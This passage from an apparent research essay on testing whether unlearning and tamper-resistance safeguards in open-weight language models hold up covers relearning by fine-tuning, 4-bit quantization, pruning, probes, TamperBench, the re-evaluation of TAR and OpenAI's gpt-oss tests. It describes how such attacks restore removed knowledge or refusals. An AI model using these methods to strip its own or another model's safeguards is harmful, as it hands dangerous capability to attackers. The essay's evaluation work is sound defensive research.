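*Rethinking Benign Relearning* argues that unlearning mostly suppresses the standard phrases around a fact. Many of the forgotten answers began with something like "The full name of the author is", and the unlearned model could no longer produce that opening. When the researchers supplied it, the model completed the name correctly about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on similarly worded questions restores the opening, and the model can then complete the name. Paraphrasing the forget set in many ways before unlearning forced the method to suppress the names themselves. After 50 steps of this unlearning,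 none of the names came back in the relearning test.

These experiments show that sentence structure matters, but they don't show that topic is unimportant. The main one involved only about ten names. In the WMDP experiment, sentences structured like the forgotten text restored almost everything. The researchers had replaced key terms with nonsense, but they left in "ACE", the abbreviation for the enzyme that the text was about, so some of the topic remained. The test also had only five questions.

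A developer who retrains a model only on general virology articles could miss knowledge that text in a different form would bring back. Testers should retrain the model separately on text with the same structure as the forget set, text on the same subject, and unrelated text, using the same number of steps for each. They should evaluate the model throughout training and report the highest recovery. Deeb and Roger's split-facts test already covers much of this, because the questions used for retraining (T) have the same format as the held-out questions (V).

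### When a correct answer isn't recovery

A model can choose the right letter on a multiple-choice test without being able to explain or use the answer. A small study posted on an internet forum examined this in versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had unlearned dangerous biology. Altering the models' internal activations to undo the unlearning raised accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 28% to 54% for an RMU model and from 34% to 58% for a variant of RMU. The author then read the models' explanations for questions where their answer had changed. Only 40% of the RMU model's explanations, and 47% of the variant's, supported the correct answer. The others contradicted it, made no sense, or didn't support it. A smaller check after fine-tuning showed a similar pattern.

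Even on questions that the same models had answered correctly all along, only 60% to 63% of the explanations were sound, so much of the nonsense came from damage that the unlearning had already done. The earlier figures therefore don't mean that more than half of the recovery was false, and the samples were small. But a developer who reports only multiple-choice scores can't tell whether an attacker would get usable answers.

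Hu and colleagues found a similar gap with RMU, where relearning easily restored multiple-choice answers but not sentence completions. This gap is some reassurance about that particular attack but poor evidence of removal, since choosing correctly also requires knowledge, and a better attack might restore the model's ability to write that knowledge out. Open-ended tests can also be too strict. Hu and colleagues counted the model's output "The Whispering Heart" as a failure because the book was called "The Whisper of Hearts", although the model had obviously retained something.

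A higher score after fine-tuning can also reflect restored general ability. The forum study also fine-tuned six unlearned models on school mathematics problems, which contain no virology. The RMU model's WMDP biology score rose from 28.1% to 69.5%, while its score on MMLU, the general test, fell from 62.5% to 59.2%. This is strong evidence that specific knowledge was still in the weights. A model unlearned by gradient ascent with a retain term rose from 26.4% to 54.1% on WMDP, but its MMLU score also rose, from 24.9% to 54.7%. The unlearning had broken the whole model, and the fine-tuning partly repaired it. The mathematics problems can't have taught it biology, but the recovered knowledge may have been ordinary biology that a model never trained on the dangerous material would also know.

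### When failure to relearn is damage

A badly damaged model may also fail to relearn anything, which can look like removal. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tested for this by measuring how unlearning changes a model's sensitivity to different texts. For each weight θᵢ they calculate

Fᵢ = average of (∂L/∂θᵢ)²

over a set of texts, where L is the model's loss. Fᵢ is high if a small change to that weight would strongly affect how well the model predicts those texts. Let F be the list of these values before unlearning and F′ the list afterwards. The structural change is then

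ΔCoFi = ‖F − F′‖ / ‖F‖ × 100%

They calculate it separately for the forget set, for related material that the model should keep, and for general text from Wikipedia. They then ran the same relearning attack on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B, each unlearned on WMDP by a different method:

| State of the model | Methods | Change on forget set | Change on general text | Accuracy regained (percentage points) |
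|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unchanged | ATU, RSV, Obliviate | up to 0.08% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Changed but working | RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Collapsed | Gradient ascent (with and without a retain term), LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 |

Six of the 11 models regained almost no accuracy, but none of the six is evidence of successful removal. The almost unchanged models had never lost the knowledge, so they had nothing to regain. The collapsed models had fallen to about chance on the forget set, but they had also lost much of their general ability. A tester who compared only the accuracy regained would rank these six above RMU, which regained 27.4 points.

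Across all 11 models, those with a larger structural change on the forget set tended to regain more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.03). This need not conflict with Siddiqui and colleagues' finding that models whose weights had moved further resisted relearning better, because the distance the weights move is a different quantity from the change in their sensitivity.

The correlation is also less informative than it looks. The three almost unchanged models rank near the bottom on both measures because their unlearning did so little. Without the collapsed models, the rank correlation is 0.68, but with only eight models left its p-value is 0.062. Ataee and Triantafillou don't treat a large change as proof of durable removal, and their measure is most useful for spotting models that need further tests. A large change on general text, for example, is a good reason to suspect that a model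 that seems to resist relearning has actually collapsed.

### What a safety case should report

A developer needs four results from each relearning test: the score on held-out facts, the score a never-trained model gets on those facts after the same relearning, general ability at three points (before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning), and the quality of open-ended answers. The invented results below show why each matters. The original model scores 70% on both the held-out quiz and the general test, and the never-trained model scores 28% on the quiz after relearning.

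| Held-out quiz after relearning | General test after relearning | Correct open-ended answers | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 68% | 50% | The knowledge was suppressed, and the attacker can use it |
| 65% | 68% | 5% | The knowledge is still there, and a better attack may make it usable |
| 28% | 30% | 0% | The model is too damaged to show whether the knowledge was removed |
| 28% | 68% | 0% | The result is consistent with removal, at least for this attack |

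The never-trained model has to go through the same search for the best relearning run. Deeb and Roger tried six learning rates, tested the model after each of six passes through the data, and kept the highest score. The best of 36 scores will usually be somewhat above the 25% expected by chance, even if the model guesses every time. This may be why the model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2%. Comparing an unlearned model's best score with chance would make it look as if some knowledge had survived.

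The safety case should also state how much hidden knowledge the test could have missed. Deeb and Roger used two held-out sets of 157 questions each, which gives a margin of error of up to 5.5 percentage points. Testing on each of their five sets in turn would reduce it to about 3.5 points. A one-point margin would take about 9,600 independent questions, more than twice as many as WMDP contains.

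## Setting the attacker's compute and data budget

A model can resist one attack almost completely and fail against a slightly larger one. *TamperBench* tested Booster, a defence meant to keep a model refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. The researchers scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (specific, convincing help). Qwen3-8B, an open model, scored 0.07 with a well-tuned version of Booster when the attack could run for at most 64 steps and only 2% of its training examples were harmful. Under a stronger attack, it scored at least 0.82.

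"Resistant to relearning" therefore means little until the developer says how much effort the testers made. An attack budget should fix five things:

- **Compute:** the GPU-hours or FLOP for the whole attack, including preparation and failed runs.
- **Data:** how many documents the attacker has, and how close they are to the forgotten material.
- **Attempts:** how many combinations of training settings the attacker tries, and how many times with each.
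- **Skill:** what the attacker knows about training models, about the subject and about the defence.
- **Time:** how long the attack may last, and the date on which the budget was realistic.

An attacker who is short of one resource can often make up for it with another. For example, an attacker who doesn't know which training settings work can try fifty of them, and one with poor data can train for longer. A developer who reports only the number of training steps therefore leaves out most of what a reviewer needs, including what data was used and how many settings were tried.

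Safe makers have long handled a similar problem. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) cites the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. People understand that a safe with this rating can still be opened.

### How defences came to look stronger than they were

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that papers on new defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other researchers test the defences, the best of them withstand only several hundred training steps. Some of the gap may come from comparing examples with steps, since 300 steps with 32 examples per step would use 9,600 examples.

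The history of TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, is better evidence because both sides counted steps. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, began with a Llama model that had already unlearned a dangerous subject. They then simulated 64-step fine-tuning attacks on it and adjusted the original weights so that the attacks would fail. The training minimises

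λ_TR · average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is low if the attacked model's next-word predictions on dangerous text are still very uncertain, and L_retain is low if the model keeps its other abilities. The two λ values set the balance between these losses.

An early version of the TAR paper claimed that the method withstood attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues reran three of the paper's fine-tuning attacks on the biology model, none longer than 1,000 steps. They used the original code and settings, with five random seeds for each attack. In the original tests, two of these attacks had left accuracy on the WMDP biology questions near chance, and the third had raised it to about 45%. In the new runs, the best of the five seeds raised accuracy above 60% for every attack,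 close to the model's score before unlearning.

Tamirisa and colleagues had reported real results, since their figures fell within the range of the new ones, but they had not run the attacks often enough to see how much the outcome varied. Qi and colleagues found the same problem with RepNoise, whose developers had reported that a model defended with it still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the training examples, the worst of five runs at some settings left the defended model about as harmful as an undefended one.

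Qi and colleagues also looked at why some attacks on TAR failed. The defence seemed to make the first few training steps unstable, which could wreck the model before it relearned anything. A small change to the training settings avoided this, and the attack then succeeded consistently. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which should have taught the model nothing about the forgotten subject, also restored most of its accuracy on that subject. TAR had evidently made the knowledge harder to recover without removing it.

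The published version of the TAR paper, which acknowledges comments from several of these critics, makes the much more modest claim of resistance to hundreds of steps. But it still summarises its results as an average over 26 attacks.

### Why the best attempt counts

An attacker who fails can try again. If each run of an attack independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n runs is

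1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run of the attack has a one in five chance of succeeding, a tester who runs it once will miss the weakness 80% of the time, while an attacker who runs it ten times will have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

Tamirisa and colleagues published the result of each attack, so we can compare the average with the attack that worked best. The table gives accuracy on WMDP for TAR and RMU:

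| Subject | No defence | RMU, average attack | RMU, best attack | TAR, average attack | TAR, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 71% | 35.2% | 68% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 51% | 27.1% | 38% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 46% | 28.6% | 36% |

On the averages, TAR is far better than RMU in biology, with a lead of about 30 points. Against the best attack, its lead is 3 points. Eighteen of the 26 attacks on the TAR biology model left it at 30% or below, which pulled the average down, but six raised it above 50%. Those eighteen failures don't protect anyone from the other six. (Each figure is also an average over three seeds, so the best single run may have done better still.)

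TAR looks more useful in chemistry and cybersecurity, where the defended model still scored about 10 points below the undefended one even after the best attack. Qi and colleagues re-evaluated only the biology version, so we don't know whether that gap would hold up under the same re-evaluation.

Ranking unlearning methods by the best attack instead of the average can also reverse their order. In biology, another method, LLMU, does better than RMU on average, with 61.3% against 64.9% (lower is better), but the best attack on LLMU reached 72% and the best on RMU reached 71%. That one-point difference could easily be chance. However, LLMU's average advantage comes mainly from two attacks that left it near 30%, and without them the two methods' averages would be about a point apart.

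The best attempt's score is the right statistic only if the attacker can tell which attempt was best. This is easy with multiple-choice questions, because WMDP is public and anyone can use it to score fifty modified models and keep the best. An attacker who needs correct laboratory advice may not be able to tell a good answer from a plausible one, but could probably still find the right model by using a public quiz, so a developer shouldn't count on the attacker failing to identify it.

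The highest score across relearning runs tends to rise with the number of runs, so readers can't interpret it unless the developer reports that number. If one run takes 10 GPU-hours, a search over 40 settings takes 400. But once somebody publishes the settings that work, the next attacker needs only one run. A safety case should therefore report the compute used by the successful run as well as the compute used by the whole search.

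### TamperBench

*TamperBench* uses this kind of search as its standard procedure and includes nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, as an ordinary user might, and six fine-tune it on harmful data in various styles and languages. The ninth changes the model's internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights.

For each pair of attack and model, the software tries 40 combinations of settings. It reports the one that makes the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test, by more than a tenth. A model that began at 45% must stay above 40.5%. The limit matters because fine-tuning can make a model comply with every request while removing most of its knowledge. Without the limit, one attack made Qwen3-8B highly compliant but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

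The limit is imprecise because *TamperBench* measures general ability on only 560 questions. The margin of error is about 4 points, nearly the whole drop allowed for a model that starts at 45%. *TamperBench* also acknowledges that a real attacker may not care about general ability. Someone who wants help with a virus can still use a model that has become bad at history. For a safety case, the test should therefore cover the abilities that the harmful task requires.

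The researchers tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had extra defences. At least one attack on each model produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. In smaller trials, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, so larger models are vulnerable too.

A form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes the model on harmful requests worded like the prompts people use to get around refusals, gave the highest score for 14 of the 21 models. A different attack did better on each of the other seven, so a developer who ran only jailbreak-tuning would have underestimated the risk from those models.

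TAR did somewhat better than the other defences, lowering the worst score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.12. But before any attack, the defended model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended one, partly because it failed to give answers in the requested format. None of the seven defences the researchers applied themselves withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

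These results are about refusals, and *TamperBench* explicitly excludes safeguards that work by ensuring a model lacks dangerous knowledge. A model whose knowledge of virology has been removed might resist tampering much better, since making it willing to answer doesn't restore that knowledge. To test a removal claim in the same way, a developer would replace the harmfulness score with accuracy on held-out facts, and allow the same 40 tries on the model that was never trained on the removed knowledge.

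### What OpenAI could do to its own model

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tested how dangerous they could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a compute budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars, which is too small to train a comparable model from scratch. The researchers played this attacker with the tools that OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

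They trained one version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as capable as possible in cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, where they judged the model to be far from dangerous. They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High", its threshold for dangerous capability.

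The training reduced refusals to almost zero, which partly explains why the biology scores rose considerably. The trained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

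The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. On the hardest tests, which simulate whole computer networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute this to general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and giving up too early, that training on security puzzles doesn't fix. OpenAI reports in the model card that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field.

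A budget based on the developer's own resources has the great advantage of being demanding, because few attackers train models better than OpenAI does. But such a budget is hard to compare with others, because outsiders don't have the same tools and "seven figures" can mean anything from $1 million to nearly $10 million.

The study also did not train gpt-oss on the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data, which is an important omission for judging removal. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that adding those documents might have raised the model's capability further. As indirect evidence that the gain would be small, they note that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, for which OpenAI had not cut back biology data in the same way. But the two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than training gpt-oss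 on the missing documents would have been. A relearning test should give the testers the material that the developer claims to have removed.

METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the study's methods before the release. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17, and OpenAI adopted nine. METR considered five of its six most urgent requests met and the sixth, for clear criteria for High capability, only partly met. OpenAI said that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not tell METR what they were. Without that figure, a reader can't check whether the model stayed below the line, however generous the budget. (METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over its published review. It says that this did not change its conclusions.)

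METR also points out that OpenAI's threat model left out legitimate developers. A biology start-up with more resources than the imagined attacker might retrain the model extensively for its own work and then publish the result, which anyone could build on.

### From threat actors to a budget

A developer can avoid choosing a budget arbitrarily by starting with the people who might attack the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint publication of the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, distinguish four kinds of actor. They don't attach numbers to them, so the budgets in the last column are invented:

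| Actor | What the actor can do | Possible test budget |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Runs existing models and published jailbreaks, without changing the weights | No training, but any modified copy available online |
| Skilled developer | Fine-tunes and edits models on one machine with public tools | 5,760 GPU-hours, public papers, 40 attempts |
| Professional team | Retrains all the weights and builds systems around the model | 100,000 GPU-hours, expert-selected papers, 200 attempts |
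| Well-resourced actor | Has expertise, private data and compute comparable to a developer's | 1 million GPU-hours, the whole forget set and private data, attempts limited only by compute |

The skilled developer's 5,760 GPU-hours are a month on a machine with eight chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip, and 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the number of tokens this buys for a 7-billion-parameter model is

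(5,760 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴) / (6 × 7 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10¹¹

That is 200 billion tokens, a thousand times what a model of this size that had never seen the dangerous material needed to learn it in the earlier invented example (200 million). So for a small model, compute hardly restricts even the second kind of actor, but data might. Five thousand papers of 10,000 tokens each make 50 million tokens. The machine could go through them about 4,000 times in the month, but the model would stop learning anything new from them long before that.

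This fits the warning in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The paper adds that nobody yet knows whether having to collect the training data would hinder an attacker much. However, Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial compute and expertise, which prevents most people from doing it.

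The attacker's compute budget also has an upper limit. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker won't use a significant fraction of the original model's training compute, because with that much the attacker could train a model without safeguards. A well-resourced actor can easily train a 7-billion-parameter model, so testing a model of that size against the actor's full budget would show very little about the unlearning. The limit is far higher for a frontier model, so the test has to be correspondingly large.

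Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it, rather than weighting the four kinds of actor by how common they are. Most people who download a model are ordinary users, and nearly all of them would fail to recover anything on their own. But a professional team or a well-resourced actor can undo the safeguards once, perhaps at a cost of $1 million, and publish the modified copy, which ordinary users can then download at no cost and run.

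That rule depends on the strongest actor being willing to share its modified model. A government with a secret weapons programme has good reason not to, while a hobbyist group may publish everything. A developer could therefore argue for a budget below the strongest actor's, but would have to account for theft, leaks and well-meaning companies like METR's start-up. The argument would also not address the risk from the secret programme itself. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, one attacker's success is harder to pass on, which is a reason to set a separate budget for each way of deploying the model.

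### Giving the budget a date

A budget that is realistic today will be too small in a few years. Let p be the number of years in which the price of compute halves, and m the number of years in which better training methods halve the compute that an attack needs. To cover an attacker whose budget today is B₀ for the next t years, the developer has to test with

B(t) = B₀ · 2^(t/p + t/m)

If p is two years, m is one year and the safety case has to last two years, the multiplier is 2³, or 8. A claim about an attacker with 1,000 GPU-hours then requires a test with 8,000 GPU-hours. Over six years, the multiplier would be 512. Nobody knows precisely what p and m will be that far ahead, so a long-lasting claim about cost is very hard to defend.

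The calculation covers only cheaper compute and gradual improvements in training, not an attack that the testers overlooked. The early claim for TAR was that it resisted attacks of 5,000 steps, but attacks of 1,000 steps succeeded, so the claim was too high by a factor of at least five. One example can't establish how large the margin should be, but it suggests that 20% or 50% would be too small for a new defence.

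An attacker's data and skill can improve suddenly. If someone publishes a well-organised collection of papers next week, the attacker's data budget will jump. Other AI models can also supply data. Wallace and colleagues used o3 to write some of their biology training material, and an attacker could do the same once a comparable model became freely available. AI coding assistants may make up for a lack of skill. The cautious choice is to assume that the attacker has the whole forget set and competent help from the start, and that only their compute grows over time.

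A safety case should state when the budget was set, how long it applies and which events would end that period early. Tse and colleagues want developers to re-test whenever they materially change a model's training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release. For a claim about relearning, the events should also include changes that help attackers, such as the publication of an attack that needs several times less compute, or the release of a document collection that the testers didn't have.

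### A standard budget or open-ended testing

If every developer used the same attacks and the same budget, anyone could compare their models. *TamperBench* comes close to this, and its results are useful because it put all 21 models through the same procedure. A standard test is also easy for researchers to repeat, and a company can't choose a weaker one without others noticing.

Developers will train against the test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* warns that poor tampering tests could encourage superficial safeguards designed to pass them. This can happen even when developers are honest. Tamirisa and colleagues added attacks to their test set after finding that they broke earlier versions of TAR. This is a sensible way to improve a defence, but an attack used to develop a defence no longer gives independent evidence about it. The team also found that TAR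 was less reliable against some kinds of fine-tuning and some learning rates that differed from those used in its training.

Open-ended testing can catch these weaknesses because the testers adapt. Qi and colleagues worked out how TAR interfered with training and designed a test around it, which they couldn't have done with a fixed list of attacks. But an attack may fail only because the testers were inexperienced or ran out of time.

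A developer needs both kinds of test. The standard test lets the developer compare a model with others and rule out weak defences with little effort. Its organisers can slow down training against it by keeping some attacks secret and replacing them regularly. The claim that no attacker within the budget can recover the knowledge should rest on the open-ended test, carried out by people who gain nothing if the model passes. These testers should have the weights, the forget set and a full description of the unlearning method, since an attacker may eventually get all three. The developer should state in the safety case how many staff-hours and GPU-hours the testers used, and whether they stopped because they ran out of ideas or because the release date arrived.

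## White-box and quantization tests

Fine-tuning is only one way to get knowledge out of a model. It changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, so it fails when no small step helps, even if the knowledge is intact.

The earlier toy model shows how this happens. The answer to question i was a · kᵢ, and setting a to 0 hid 100 intact answers, which came back after training on a single question. Suppose the developer adds a second shared weight, b, making the answer a · b · kᵢ, and sets both a and b to 0. Changing a, b or kᵢ alone then leaves the answer at 0, so fine-tuning finds no direction that reduces the error and the model never relearns. A never-trained model, with a and b at 1 and every kᵢ at 0, learns normally. The suppressed model therefore looks better than the never-trained one on a relearning test, but anyone who sets a and b to 1 gets all 100 answers back at once.

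Something similar happens with safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested three open-weight models without training them. It either gave the model a malicious system prompt and the opening words of a reply, or removed the signal for refusal from its activations. Safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning still failed, and the models gave many more harmful answers. These models had not been through unlearning, so the result is weak evidence of how much knowledge unlearning leaves behind, but it shows that resistance to fine-tuning need not extend to other kinds of tampering.

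### Rounding the weights

Quantization stores each weight at lower precision. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to one of them. Suppose the 16 values are the multiples of 0.1 from −0.7 to 0.8, and a tiny model gives the right answer whenever two of its weights add up to more than 0.58.

| Version | Weights | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.32 and 0.31 | 0.63 | Right |
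| Unlearned | 0.29 and 0.28 | 0.57 | Wrong |
| Original, at 4 bits | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.60 | Right |
| Unlearned, at 4 bits | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.60 | Right |

Unlearning moved each weight by 0.03. That was enough to change the answer, but both weights still round to 0.3, so at 4 bits the unlearned model is identical to the original.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues documented this effect in language models in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024). According to *Forgetting That Sticks*, they reported recovery of up to 83%.

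Rounding a model's weights has a big advantage over relearning as a test. It gives the model no new information, so the tester doesn't have to separate old knowledge from newly taught knowledge. If the model's score on supposedly forgotten facts jumps after rounding, those facts must already have been in the weights.

A replication posted on an internet forum used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the TOFU benchmark, which asks about invented authors. It also tested pruning, which compresses a model by setting its smallest weights to zero. The score is the average probability the model assigns to the correct answers about the authors to be forgotten. A model that had learned about every author scored 0.992, and one that had never learned about the authors to be forgotten scored 0.104.

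| Unlearning method | Uncompressed | 8 bits | 4 bits | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

Before compression, every method scored below the never-trained model, which would normally count as success. After quantization to 4 bits, gradient ascent and RMU regained more than 60% of the gap between the never-trained model and the full model, while SimNPO, a simpler form of negative preference optimisation, regained about 12%. SimNPO had changed the weights two to four times as much as the other methods, so rounding reversed less of the change. But pruning 30% of the weights restored nearly all the removed knowledge for all three methods.

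Pruning worked so well partly because unlearning had concentrated its changes in small weights. In one type of layer, 76% of the weights that gradient ascent had changed most were among the smallest tenth, which pruning removes first. Pruning 20% of the weights also raised this model's general usefulness score from 0.465 to 0.637, close to the never-trained model's 0.648. A developer who pruned the model to make it cheaper to run would see it improve on ordinary tests and might not notice that the forgotten facts had returned.

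The replication was a first research project from a training course, so it carries less weight than a reviewed study. It also used invented facts added through fine-tuning, and dangerous knowledge from the original training may respond differently. Still, the differences are far too large to blame on a slightly inaccurate baseline.

The 8-bit results were almost the same as the uncompressed ones, so a developer who tested only 8-bit compression would have missed the problem. Testers should try every common format and compress the never-trained model the same way for comparison.

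### A method built to survive rounding

*Forgetting That Sticks* proposes MANSU, an unlearning method whose changes to the weights are too large for rounding to remove. In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary unlearning changes a typical weight by about 0.000001, while the narrowest step between 4-bit values is about 0.00084, or 840 times larger.

MANSU first estimates which layers contribute most to the model's answers on the forget set. It then trains about 3% of the model's weights, avoiding those that matter most for the retain set. Finally, it enlarges any change that is smaller than a rounding step until it is as big as one. The paper reports these scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

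| Version | WMDP biology | WMDP biology at 4 bits | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3% | not reported | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
| SimNPO | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% |
| MANSU | 43.0% | 39.0% | 57.3% |

MANSU kept most of the model's general ability, and rounding the weights did not reverse the unlearning. But the model still answered 39% of the biology questions correctly at 4 bits, well above chance. MANSU did much worse on Qwen-3-8B, lowering the score only from 80.3% to 61.7%, or 58.1% at 4 bits. That model still answered most of the questions without any attack, so the unlearning failed.

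MANSU's advantage over older methods is also small in the Llama biology test, where negative preference optimisation came within a few points of it on every measure. The paper doesn't give the original model's score at 4 bits, so we can't tell whether MANSU's further drop of four points comes from better unlearning or from the damage that rounding does to any model.

The results for gradient ascent don't fully fit the explanation that small changes round away. If rounding had removed all of them, accuracy would have returned to roughly the original 76%, but it rose only from 26% to 31%. One reason is that some weights lie so close to a rounding boundary that even a tiny change moves them across it. If the weights are spread evenly between boundaries, about one in 840 will cross. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is nearly 10 million, each moving by a full step. Gradient ascent had also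 badly damaged the model, as its MMLU score of 23.5% shows, so there may have been little working knowledge left to recover.

A method can also survive rounding because it had little effect to begin with. Across 94 experiments with other methods, *Forgetting That Sticks* found that preference-based methods and methods that protect the retain set lowered accuracy on the forget set by only 1.6 percentage points on average. The developer therefore has to report the score before and after rounding, as well as the difference.

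To check whether MANSU had dismantled the knowledge, the paper introduces circuit attribution divergence (CAD). Let sₑ be the estimated contribution of connection e to the model's answers before unlearning, and s′ₑ its contribution afterwards. Then

CAD = Σ |sₑ − s′ₑ| / Σ |sₑ|

If three connections contribute 5, 3 and 2 before unlearning and 1, 0 and 1 afterwards, CAD is (4 + 3 + 1) / 10, or 0.8. A value near 0 means the original pathway is intact. MANSU scored 1.143 on the biology questions, while LUNAR, a method that redirects the model's activations, scored 0.041.

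A low CAD is a useful warning, but a high one doesn't establish removal. SimNPO scored 1.433 on the same test while ruining the model, and *Forgetting That Sticks* says that CAD must be read alongside a measure of damage elsewhere. Suppression could also raise CAD. In the toy model, setting a to 0 reduces the contribution of every kᵢ to 0, which gives a CAD of 1 even though all 100 answers are still in the model. MANSU's main experiments are about compression, and it would still need a relearning test before it could support a removal claim.

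### Reading the internals

A linear probe, the simple classifier that Li and colleagues used to look for hidden knowledge, reads a model's activations. For a question with four options, it calculates a score for each option k:

scoreₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

Here h is the list of activations in one layer, and wₖ and bₖ are numbers that the probe learns from questions with known answers. The tester runs the probe on new questions and takes the option with the highest score as the probe's answer. If the model gets 25% right, no better than guessing, and the probe gets 60% right, something in the activations distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, although the model doesn't use it.

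A probe that picks correct answers is far from showing that the model has a usable capability. The probe is trained on correct answers that the model may be unable to produce, and it only has to choose among four options, not write a working protocol. It may also rely on general biology, or on clues in the wording of the options, that a probe on a never-trained model would pick up just as well. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that evaluations often add information to a model, which makes it hard to tell what was there before. Testers should therefore train the same kind of probe on the never-trained model and report the difference in accuracy.

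*Suppression is not Deletion* found that probes of code models could still tell outdated library features from current ones after unlearning. This is decent evidence that traces of the knowledge remain, but it doesn't show that the models can write code with the outdated features.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) combined probes with changed prompts. It tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP biology questions that were reworded as poems or conversations, translated, or put after irrelevant text. Zephyr-7B got 66.5% right before unlearning and about 30% after unlearning with either RMU or ELM (Erasure of Language Memory).

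Putting irrelevant Hindi text before the question raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3%. Probes detected little of the knowledge in its activations when it read the ordinary questions, but were much more accurate when the Hindi text was added. The knowledge was still in the weights, so testers should run probes on altered prompts as well as the original ones.

None of the changed prompts had much effect on RMU, and probes found no meaningful information in its activations. Jang and colleagues concluded that RMU removes knowledge more robustly than ELM. The relearning evidence contradicts this, since fine-tuning restored most of what RMU had apparently removed, both in Deeb and Roger's tests and in the forum study that used school mathematics.

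The probe missed the knowledge because it reads activations, and the knowledge is in the weights. When a = 0 in the toy model, a probe that reads the product a · kᵢ finds 0 for every question. RMU similarly disrupts the activations partway through the model, so the later layers may never retrieve the facts they store. A positive probe result is therefore good evidence of suppression if a never-trained model doesn't show the same result, but a negative result is weak evidence of removal.

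Jang and colleagues also noticed that the RMU model answered with a letter from A to D only about 40% of the time. Those answers were right about 40% of the time, and counting the rest as guesses gave an overall score of about 30%. Reporting only the overall score hides the difference between a model that lacks the knowledge and one that can't answer with a letter.

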